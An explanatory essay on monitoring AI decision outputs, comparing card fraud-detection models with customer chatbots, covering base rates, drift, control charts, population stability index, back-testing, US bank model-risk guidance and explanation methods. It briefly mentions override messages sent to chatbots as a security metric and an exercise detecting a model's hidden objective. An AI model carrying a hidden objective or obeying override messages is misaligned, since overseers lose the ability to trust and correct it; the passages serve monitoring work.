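# Continuous Monitoring of AI Decision Outputs: Chatbot Replies and Opaque Fraud-Detection Decisions

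## What is monitored and why some decisions are hard to audit

Continuous monitoring of AI decision outputs means repeatedly measuring what an AI system produces while an organisation is using it, with a rule for when somebody has to act on the measurements. Banks monitor the models that flag suspicious payments, and banks, airlines and benefits agencies monitor the chatbots that answer their customers. The operator is the organisation that uses such a system and is responsible for its outputs. Often another company, the provider, supplies the underlying model. An operator can usually see every output but often cannot see how the system arrived at it, because the system is proprietary, secret or too complex. Engineers call such a system a black box.

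Fraud models and chatbots are hard to check for nearly opposite reasons, which become clear from following a single decision through each.

### One card payment

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes five layers of control for card payments, modelled on the system their industrial partner ran. For an online purchase, the "terminal" queries the card issuer's server and checks the card's status, balance and spending limit within a few milliseconds. If-then rules, which fraud investigators write by hand, then block payments that look plainly fraudulent, such as an internet payment to an unsecured website.

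If the payment passes, the software adds to the raw record, which holds little more than the merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time. It computes further inputs, called features, that compare the purchase with the cardholder's history, such as average spending, the number of purchases that day and the location of the last few purchases. A €400 purchase, for example, is more informative when the Cardholder's normal spending is known to be €30. Two layers then use these features. Handwritten scoring rules assign a number to patterns that investigators already know. In the paper's example, a rule gives a fraud score of 0.95 to a purchase made within an hour of one on another continent. The other layer, a statistical model that engineers train on past payments, estimates the probability of fraud from many features at once.

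The operator must set a threshold before a fraud model's score can produce a decision. In the pipeline that *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework* (2026) describes, engineers fix the threshold during testing, and the system compares each payment's score with it before executing the payment. The system then allows the payment, holds it for verification or blocks it. A decision to block a payment or send it for review is called a flag. Banks may also apply business and fraud rules after the model, as *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes, so an auditor who has only the score may not be able to reconstruct the outcome.

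In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, the model scores payments that have already gone through, so a flag leads to a blocked card, which protects later purchases but not the flagged one. In the last layer, a human investigator sees the case with its scores, phones the cardholder and records the payment as genuine or fraudulent, and this finding is the label. *Credit card fraud detection system*, part of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, says that recent systems can text the cardholder without involving an investigator when a score is very high.

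An operator can log every step of a decision: the raw record, the features, the versions of the model and the rules, the score, the threshold in force, the rules that fired, the outcome, and later the label with its date and source. The log needs to keep the feature values as they were at the time of the decision, because a feature like "average spending this month" will change by next month, and an auditor who recomputes it then will get a different score. With a full log, she can rerun the decision exactly, but she still may not know why those features produced a score of 0.93 rather than 0.40.

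### One customer question

Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether she can get a refund on a ticket she bought yesterday. The software builds a prompt for the language model from the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and her question. Many systems also search the operator's own documents and add a few passages to the prompt, in this case perhaps from the refund policy. The model generates the reply piece by piece, typically drawing each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates. A filter may check the reply before the customer sees it.

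A chatbot's log can hold the full prompt, the retrieved passages with their versions, the provider's model name and version, the settings that control randomness, the reply, any action by the filter, and what the customer did next. The retrieved passages are worth storing because, when a reply is wrong, they show whether the search step fetched an outdated policy or the model misstated the current one. Those faults need different repairs. In practice, these records are often spread across different machines, some of which belong to other companies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. It also records practitioners' worries about how to review logs without invading users' privacy.

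### Precision, recall and the base rate

Once labels exist, an operator can count a fraud model's errors. The count depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent. For example, if 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, the base rate is 0.1%. If the model flags 800 of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the 999,000 honest ones, it wrongly flags 4,995 payments.

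Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 800 out of 5,795, or about 14%. About six in seven flagged payments are therefore honest, even though the model correctly leaves 99.5% of honest payments unflagged. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9% of all payments, while this one is right on about 99.5%.

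In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and a share *f* of honest payments wrongly flagged,

precision = *r·b* / (*r·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Frauds made up about 0.2% of the online purchases in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data from 2013 to 2015, and at that rate the same model's precision would be about 24%. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) covers all payments with cards issued in the EU and European Economic Area, and gives fraud rates between 0.014% and 0.016% by number of transactions in each half-year from 2022 to 2024. At 0.015%, the precision would fall to a little over 2%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate, and it can change from one month to the next even if the model stays the same.

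Investigators' time sets another limit. They can check only a few alerts a day, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may start to ignore alerts if too many prove false. They therefore measure precision among the *k* riskiest cards, where *k* is the number investigators can check. In their example, investigators check 100 cards and find 40 fraudulent, on a day when 50 cards in all were fraudulent. Precision is 40%, but the highest possible precision that day was 50%, so the system achieved 80% of what was possible. The operator doesn't learn the total number of fraudulent cards until some days later.

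None of these numbers stays put. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or outputs, or in the relation between the inputs and the truth. Heavier spending in the holidays is drift. So, for a chatbot, is a provider's update that changes the replies. Concept drift is the narrower case in which the same inputs come to mean something different, and fraudsters cause it on purpose. The EBA (2025) reported a rise in fraud that works by manipulating legitimate customers into authenticating the payment themselves. A successful authentication check was once fairly good evidence that a payment was honest, and against this kind of fraud it is much weaker. (Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use "concept drift" more loosely, for changes in honest spending as well.)

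### Late truth and missing truth

The cardholder either made a flagged payment or did not, but the operator may take days to find out. In one real system, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the operator had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; most took up to a week or ten days. Nobody ever checks the great majority of payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that the system counts a payment as genuine by default if no cardholder disputes it within a set period, so some payments labelled "genuine" are frauds that nobody noticed. The labels are also selective, because the decision on a payment helps determine whether anyone can observe its outcome. To partly offset this, some operators send a few random payments for review whatever their score, which *FAA Framework* (2025) calls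 routine.

With a chatbot the difficulty is nearly the reverse, because anyone can read the reply immediately but it can be hard to establish whether it was right. A reply about the refund policy can be checked against the facts, but a question about which savings account would suit a customer has several defensible answers, and no label will ever settle it. Rao and colleagues report that evaluators often have no reliable reference for grading a language model's output. The same question can also produce a different reply each time, so one good answer in a test is weaker evidence than it would be for a fraud model, which normally gives identical inputs the same score. An operator therefore has to sample many replies and have a person or another model grade them.

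### Complexity, trade secrets and deliberate secrecy

People call a decision opaque in at least three different situations, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

Complexity is the most familiar reason a decision is hard to audit. The statistical model in the card system combines many features in ways that may not match any rule a person could state, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators can neither interpret it nor edit it by hand. Publishing its code would not help them. The remedies are technical: a simpler model, a separate method that computes an explanation after the fact (a post-hoc explanation), or testing the model's behaviour without trying to understand its inner workings.

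Trade secrecy is a legal and commercial obstacle to auditing. A bank that buys fraud scores from a vendor may be unable to see how the vendor computes them, even if the method is a simple formula. An airline that rents a language model may have the same problem. The remedy is access through a contract, a confidentiality agreement or a legal duty to disclose, because explanation techniques can't help if the vendor won't let anyone run them.

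Deliberate secrecy has a different justification. The card system's blocking rules are if-then statements that anyone could understand, but the same paper prints an invented example because the real rules are confidential. The usual argument is that a fraudster who knew the system blocks payments above €500 would steal €499. If that is right, publishing the rules would make them ineffective, and the sensible remedy is to show them to an examiner who is bound to keep them secret.

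A single decision can be opaque in all three ways at once. If an operator says the algorithm is too complex when the actual obstacle is a vendor contract, its auditors will pursue the wrong remedy.

### Monitoring, audit and what practitioners report

An audit examines a system against stated criteria, once or repeatedly, and is done by someone who did not build the system, whereas monitoring is usually done by the operator, continuously or at short intervals. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) argue in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* that systems which learn and adapt strain traditional periodic auditing. For example, the card system's operator typically retrains the model at the end of every day, so an annual audit of the model itself would examine one of about 365 versions. An audit of the retraining procedure would stay relevant for longer. Continuous auditing, an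 idea from financial auditing, tries to keep up with such changes through automatic checks against the auditor's criteria.

Practitioners haven't agreed on these distinctions. At the workshops behind the NIST report, participants asked how monitoring differs from an audit and whether "continuous" really means continuous. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the report, NIST AI 800-4, in March 2026. The report defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement, potentially continuous, of a system in at least partial operation. Tracking, evaluation and data collection all count, even if no one acts on the results.

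To write it, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for NIST's AI Consortium. (The listed attendance adds up to 216, but the figure given in the text is over 250.) They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The result was six categories of monitoring. The examples in the right-hand column illustrate these categories for the two systems followed here.

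| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Precision of fraud flags, month by month |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service | How long a payment waits for its score |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency for the people who use it | Share of chatbot users who then ask for a person |
| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Messages written to override the operator's instructions |
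| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Replies that stray into regulated financial advice |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects | Honest customers in one region losing their cards more often |

The longer part of the report covers what practitioners find difficult. They said that they lack trusted standards and that it is often unclear what to measure, how to measure it, and what to do about an anomaly. The last problem is serious because measurement can't protect anybody without a plan for acting on it.

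They also said that developers don't know how people use their models unless operators tell them, and that operators cannot see how outside applications handle their data. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent either side from sharing logs. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to detect a model's hidden objective. Success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

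This is all testimony, much of it near-verbatim notes from people who chose to attend, and it concerns generative AI more than fraud models. It is decent evidence of where practitioners have difficulty, but it doesn't indicate how many operators do.

People who work on these problems have proposed four ways to check such systems. One is to judge a system by its measured results, whether or not anyone can explain how it reaches them. Another is to require a reason for each decision, so that the person affected can contest it and staff can correct it. A third, for chatbots, is to have other models review the replies, because there are too many for people to read. The fourth is to have outsiders do the checking, since an operator has a stake in what its own monitoring finds.

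## The case for judging a system by its measured results

A bank can measure how often its fraud model is wrong without knowing why the model gave a payment its score. People who favor judging systems by their results think this error rate should decide whether the bank may use the model. They would require the bank to measure errors on real cases, compare them with the errors of the alternative, and repair or withdraw the model when its errors grow too large. If the bank does this, they see no reason to give up a good model merely because nobody can explain it.

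Much of the argument rests on comparing an unexplained model with what would replace it. A bank that drops its model still has to decide which payments to stop, and it will fall back on handwritten rules, a simpler model or investigators' judgement, all of which make mistakes too. A rule that blocks every large purchase from abroad is easy to understand, but the bank can only tell whether it is a good rule by counting how many thieves and how many honest travellers it stops.

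In a well-known 2001 paper, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman argued that researchers should treat the process behind their data as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts cases it has not seen. He complained that most of his colleagues instead assumed a simple formula for how their data arose, fitted it, and then drew conclusions about the formula. He also distrusted the explanations that simple models seem to offer. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five inputs from 30 candidates, and many of the resulting models may predict almost equally well while giving different accounts of which inputs matter. An analyst can test the predictions on new cases but has much less evidence for choosing between the accounts.

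This argument is about whether an operator should use a model at all. It doesn't settle what a bank owes a customer whose card it has blocked.

### From telephone bills to bank models

Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described an early system of this kind in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991), drawing on their work at AT&T Bell Laboratories. AT&T's billing ran on large databases with few paper records, which made it hard to audit through occasional visits and document samples. Their software took figures from the billing system's reports as it ran, compared each with a standard set by the auditors, and raised an alarm when the two were too far apart. The auditors then investigated the alarms.

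Bank supervisors reached a similar arrangement because they worried about losses from bad models. In April 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked banks to examine whether a model's design made sense, to monitor the model in use, and to compare its outputs with what happened. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The supervisors have thus endorsed a moderate form of the view, in which measured results carry a great deal of weight but banks have always had to examine the design as well.

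### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that the definition is narrower than the 2011 one. In the card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, it would clearly cover the statistical model but probably not the handwritten blocking rules, which also stop payments.

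The amount of checking depends on how much the model matters, which the agencies call materiality. They assess it by the model's exposure (how far business decisions depend on its output) and its purpose. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. The agencies also want banks to consider models together, because several models using the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

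A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or watching it more closely in the meantime. Part of validation is checking what the agencies call conceptual soundness, meaning the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. They write that examining a model's theory may suit some models, while for others it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or to benchmark against other models, which is an important concession to black boxes. An interpretability measure might estimate which inputs move a fraud score most. Benchmarking doesn't require explaining how the model works. The bank still has to document how it built the model, but it doesn't have to produce a theory of why the model works.

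Outcomes analysis is the agencies' term for comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes. If it reveals material errors, or persistent deviations beyond the bank's thresholds, the bank may need to adjust the model, recalibrate it (rescale its outputs to match observed rates) or rebuild it. Banks use ongoing monitoring to check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. The agencies say an effective plan may include procedures for responding to problems, which would address a complaint from practitioners at the NIST workshops that they often don't know what to do about an anomaly. The agencies give no numbers, so each bank chooses its own thresholds.

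The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", a term it keeps from 2011, meaning that objective experts should criticise a model throughout its life, from development to monitoring. They need the knowledge to do it well, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. They can be the bank's own employees. The agencies care more about how rigorous the review is than about which part of the organisation the reviewers work in.

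SR 26-2 applies the same principles to a model that a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the method secret. The bank, or an outside party it hires, should validate the product, learn what it can about the design and development data, and keep comparing the vendor's outputs with outcomes. Judging by results has a practical advantage here, because the bank already holds both the scores and the later findings of fraud, so a secretive vendor can obstruct this comparison less than the other steps.

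### How far the guidance reaches

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. But the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A footnote in SR 26-2 explains that supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too.

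*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the 2011 guidance was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models. The text of SR 26-2 lends this reading some support, since it calls continued use of models essential to banks' competitiveness. The reading also fits the argument from alternatives. But a bank can only claim that its model beats the alternative if it has measured both, and SR 26-2 gives banks more freedom than before to decide how carefully to measure them.

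The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, that is, systems that produce text or other content and systems that take actions with some independence. The agencies' reason is that both are new and changing fast. So SR 26-2 covers a bank's conventional fraud model but not its chatbot. (An airline or a benefits agency is outside bank supervision altogether.)

In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds, "in the near future". There is no sign that the request had appeared by mid-November 2026. A 9 July briefing by the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described it as planned. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI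 threats grow*.

The OCC has since addressed the gap on its own with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners issued on 4 November. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for artificial intelligence.) The framework suggests that controls could grow stricter with the consequences of a failure, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that helps staff write drafts.

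Validating a chatbot once, before launch, may not be enough. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, gives two reasons: outputs vary from one run to the next, and a change to the model, the prompt or a supplier's software can alter behaviour. The harms the OCC has in mind include false statements to customers about fees, interest rates and account status, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. The OCC's framework creates no new duties for banks.

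### Flag rates, score distributions and control charts

The easiest way to monitor a fraud model is to plot the share of payments it flags each day. The operator can do this the same evening because it doesn't need to know which payments were fraudulent. It should also plot the distribution of scores, since the flag rate can stay level even when there is a fault. For example, if a broken data feed raises thousands of scores from 0.1 to 0.6 and the threshold for flagging is 0.9, the number of flags won't change.

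A control chart tells the operator which movements deserve attention. Walter Shewhart devised it in 1924 at Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, to separate ordinary variation in factory output from signs of a fault. For a flag rate, the operator takes the average rate *p* from a period when the system was working well, notes the number of payments *n* in a day, and draws limits at

*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

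Suppose a bank scores 100,000 payments a day and normally flags 0.58% of them, or 580. The standard deviation is about 24 flags, so limits set three standard deviations from the mean are roughly 508 and 652. By chance alone, the daily count would fall outside these limits about once every 370 days, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms.

The formula accounts only for chance, but people also spend differently on Saturdays and before holidays, so its limits are usually too narrow for payment data. The operator can compare each day with similar days, or widen the limits to match the variation it has seen between ordinary days, as David Laney proposed in *Improved Control Charts for Attributes* (2002).

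An alarm on a chart like this shows a change, which isn't necessarily an error. The system may be flagging more transactions because fraud has increased, customers are shopping differently, or the model has a fault. Someone has to find out which, using confirmed labels or, before those arrive, methods that estimate performance without them.

### The population stability index

Banks often reduce a shift in the whole score distribution to one number, the population stability index (PSI). The operator chooses a baseline period and divides the scores into bands. It works out the share of baseline cases in each band (the expected share) and the share of recent cases (the actual share), and then adds up over all the bands

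(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share).

Suppose the share of payments with low scores has fallen from 50% to 40%, the share with middling scores has stayed at 30%, and the share with high scores has risen from 20% to 30%.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
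| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and a fall in one band can't cancel a rise in another. The ten-point rise in the high band adds more than the ten-point fall in the low band because it is larger relative to the band's starting share. An empty band makes the logarithm undefined, so analysts merge bands or substitute a very small share.

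By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no important change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything above 0.25 is a major shift. The example's 0.063 would pass, even though 50% more payments now get high scores. These thresholds come from credit scoring, where handbooks such as Edward Lewis's *An Introduction to Credit Scoring* (1994) and Naeem Siddiqi's *Credit Risk Scorecards* (2006) present them as rules of thumb. The thresholds are not based on a calculation of how many false alarms they cause or how many real problems they miss.

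Fixed thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) can mislead because the index depends on sample size. Bilal Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo showed in *Statistical Properties of the Population Stability Index* (2020) that, when nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (*B* − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *B* is the number of bands, *n* the number of baseline cases and *m* the number of recent cases. With ten bands and 100 cases in each period, that average is 0.18, so a stable model would usually exceed a threshold of 0.1 and appear to need investigation. With a million cases in each period, the average is 0.000018, and the same threshold is thousands of times larger.

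Fraud detection poses a worse problem, because the cases that matter are a tiny part of the distribution. Suppose the model flags 0.58% of payments one month and 1.16% the next, with no other change in the pattern of scores. Investigators' workload has doubled, and so has the number of customers with a blocked card. Yet the PSI is only about 0.004 when payments are divided into flagged and unflagged. An operator that watched only the index and its usual thresholds would conclude that the model was stable.

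### Back-testing

Back-testing compares a model's predictions with what later happened, over a period that its developers did not use to build it. For a fraud model whose scores are meant as probabilities, the operator saves each score when the model produces it and waits until most of the labels have arrived. The operator then groups the payments by score and compares the predicted number of frauds in each group with the number found. If 10,000 payments had scores close to 0.02, about 200 should turn out to be fraudulent. If the operator finds 260, the excess is over four standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the scores for that group are almost a quarter too low. If the scores only rank payments by risk, the operator back-tests precision and recall instead.

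Bank supervisors have based penalties on this kind of count for decades. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. Each model had to forecast a loss that the bank would exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors then counted the days in the last 250 on which losses had been larger. Up to four such days brought no penalty. If there were five or more, the bank's capital requirement could rise on a fixed scale, and if there were ten or more, supervisors presumed that the model was faulty.

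A perfectly accurate model would still reach five bad days about 11% of the time. The committee accepted some false alarms in order to catch more bad models, and it published the trade-off in advance. Supervisors could judge a model without understanding it because everyone could see the trading loss the next day. It is much harder to get such quick and visible results for fraud detection.

### Running a challenger alongside

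A back-test shows how often a model errs but not whether another would do better. To find out, an operator can run a second model, the challenger, alongside the one in use. Both score every payment, but only the current model's scores take effect. After the labels arrive, the operator compares the two at the same workload, for instance on the 100 cards that each model scored as riskiest each day.

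Most of the information about which of two fraud-detection models is better comes from the cases where they disagree. Suppose that over a month the current model and a challenger each pick 3,000 cards to investigate, and 2,400 of these are the same. The shared cards don't help compare the models, which leaves the 600 that each model picked alone. Investigators find fraud on 150 of the current model's 600 and 210 of the challenger's. If the models were equally good, these 360 frauds should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 150 to 210 would be rare. The challenger has found 60 more frauds with the same amount of investigators' time.

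The comparison is biased if investigators check only the current model's alerts. A fraud that only the challenger flagged would then count as a false alarm unless the cardholder noticed and complained, so the current model would tend to score better regardless of which model was better. Investigators therefore need to check some of the transactions the challenger flags as well.

The challenger can be a simple model that staff can read. If it does as well as the black box, the argument from results gives no reason to keep the black box.

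### Significant but trivial changes

Statisticians have a standard objection to this testing. With enough cases, a difference is nearly always statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, even if the difference is too small to matter. If a bank scores ten million payments a month and its flag rate rises from 0.580% to 0.590%, the usual test gives a probability of about 0.3% that chance would produce so large a gap. Most analysts would call that highly significant, but the number of flags has only risen from 58,000 to 59,000. Mingfeng Lin, Henry Lucas and Galit Shmueli showed the same effect with more than 340,000 eBay camera auctions in *Too Big to Fail* (2013). A monitoring system that raises an alarm at every significant result will therefore raise alarms almost constantly.

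The reply is to set thresholds by the size of the change. Before looking at the data, the bank decides how large a change would make it act differently. Perhaps its investigators can absorb 10% more alerts, or an extra 5,800 a month. The bank then estimates the change with a margin of error, here 1,000 extra alerts give or take about 670. The whole range is above zero and far below 5,800, so the bank can record a real but harmless change and leave the model alone. A large sample helps because it makes the estimate more precise.

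I think the reply answers the objection, but the operator must choose the right quantities to measure. A rise of 1,000 flags is trivial if it is spread across the country but serious if it is concentrated among customers in one small town, so operators also compare groups. Averages can also hide rare disasters. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's examiners may look at whether a bank monitors infrequent events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. Sequential tests are designed to control the risk of false alarms that builds up when an operator checks its thresholds every day.

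Under SR 26-2, the bank also decides what counts as trivial, so it can make its monitoring look reassuring by setting lax thresholds. The people who provide effective challenge are supposed to object, but they may work for the same bank.

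## The case for requiring reasons for each decision

Reasons help people contest individual decisions in a way that an error rate can't, because an error rate describes many decisions together. Suppose a bank blocks a customer's card while she is abroad. Knowing that the bank's model lets 99.5% of honest payments through doesn't help her show that hers was honest. If she knew that the model had treated her phone as a new device, she could reply that she has used it for two years and that the bank's records are out of date.

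Auditors need reasons too, because a model can do well for a while by relying on something improper or irrelevant. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images. The word described the X-ray machine, not the patient, so the network's accuracy could drop when a hospital bought new equipment. A fraud model might use a customer's postcode as a stand-in for ethnic origin. Comparing error rates between groups could reveal the harm, but the auditor would still have to find which input caused it.

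People who want a reason for each decision disagree about which models can give one. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions, operators should use models simple enough to read. Others accept a complex model if a separate method can compute the reasons afterwards.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin gives the example of a three-rule model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use. A defendant can check the three rules against his own record. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of inputs, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs will contain at least one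 mistake, and a defendant who can't see how each input affects the prediction won't know which mistakes matter.

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations partly on logical grounds. The explanations she means come from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation always matched the original, the operator could use it and discard the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that nobody can trust it.

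An operator can catch some of these failures by running both models on the same payment and checking whether they disagree. Cases where the models agree for different reasons are harder to notice. Rudin thinks this happened when journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that never used race could produce the same pattern.

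The argument also works best against explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "the bank would have accepted this payment from your usual phone", can be exactly true, and the bank can check it by running the model again. Rudin objects that partial explanations may leave out too much. She shows an image in which nearly the same highlighted areas "explain" both the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

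### Whether simplicity costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires complexity. She writes that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the inputs are structured and meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the results and correcting the faults it found in the data. Payment records are also structured and meaningful, so her claim should apply to them.

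People who prefer complex models dispute this. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) say that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, although they were not writing about fraud. Siddhartha Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared methods on real card payments in *Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud* (2011). Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did better overall than logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and did particularly well among the highest-scoring payments, which are the ones investigators have time to check.

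Differences far below one percentage point matter in fraud detection. Suppose a simple model wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments, and a complex one catches as much fraud but wrongly flags only 0.4%. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, the complex model wrongly flags about 1,000 fewer honest payments per million payments.

Rare fraud also causes trouble for the algorithms that build readable models. Rudin describes algorithms that look for the model with the smallest value of

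share of cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules.

If *λ* is 0.01, a rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. But when only 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a model with no rules is wrong on just 0.1% of them, so no rule could qualify. Engineers would have to use a much smaller *λ* or count a missed fraud as far worse than a false alarm.

None of this proves that a readable model would do worse at a particular bank. Rudin suggests a rule that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A bank could meet the weaker rule by running a readable model as a challenger, and I think that is the better place to start because it would produce the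 evidence both sides lack.

Some operators fear that fraudsters would exploit a model they could read. Rudin replies that people can usually game a system only if its designers measured the wrong thing. For example, someone who improves her credit score should have become more creditworthy. This reply is weaker for fraud, because a thief can learn to keep each payment below €500 and continue stealing. However, a bank can keep a readable model private while letting its own staff and auditors read it.

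### Reason codes and counterfactual explanations

Three common kinds of post-hoc explanation are easiest to compare on a small model. Suppose it has two inputs: whether the payment comes from a new device and whether the merchant is foreign. The score is 2 with neither, 10 with only a new device, 6 with only a foreign merchant, and 30 with both. The bank blocks payments that score above 20, and the customer abroad has made one that scores 30.

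A reason code is a short standard phrase for an input that raised the score, such as "unrecognised device". US lenders have long used such phrases because Regulation B requires them to state the main reasons for refusing credit. (The regulation exempts most refusals to authorise a payment at the point of sale, so it does little for this customer.) The bank would send her two codes, one for the device and one for the merchant. She could read them easily, but she couldn't tell from them that neither input would have triggered the block on its own.

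Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. The customer could get either of two such explanations. The payment would have gone through with a score of 6 if she had used her usual phone, or with a score of 10 if the merchant had been domestic.

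With many inputs, software has to search for the altered payment *x′* that gives the smallest value of

*λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*),

where *f* is the model, *y′* is the score that would reverse the decision, and *d* measures how far the altered payment is from the real one, *x*. A larger *λ* forces the score closer to *y′*. The operator has to decide what counts as a small change. It may treat a different phone as a smaller change than a different merchant, or the reverse, and that choice determines which explanation the customer receives. Rudin makes a related objection, that the smallest change may differ from one person to another.

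### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a score among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. For the customer's payment, the analyst starts from the score with neither input, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

| Order | New device adds | Foreign merchant adds |
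|---|---|---|
| Device first | 10 − 2 = 8 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Merchant first | 30 − 6 = 24 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |

The device therefore contributes 16 points and the merchant 12. Together they account for the full 28-point rise from the starting score of 2 to the final score of 30.

For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

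where the sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model knows only those inputs. Lundberg and Lee applied this to machine learning under the name SHAP, and proved that it is the only method of its kind with a certain set of desirable properties.

Shapley values are easy to misread. The device has a Shapley value of 16, but the score would fall by 24, from 30 to 6, if the device were familiar. *IDP-PGFE* (2022), a paper on predicting disruptions in fusion reactors, warns against this confusion. The values also don't show how much the inputs depend on each other. Alone, the device adds 8 points and the merchant adds 4. The combination adds another 16, which the method splits equally between them.

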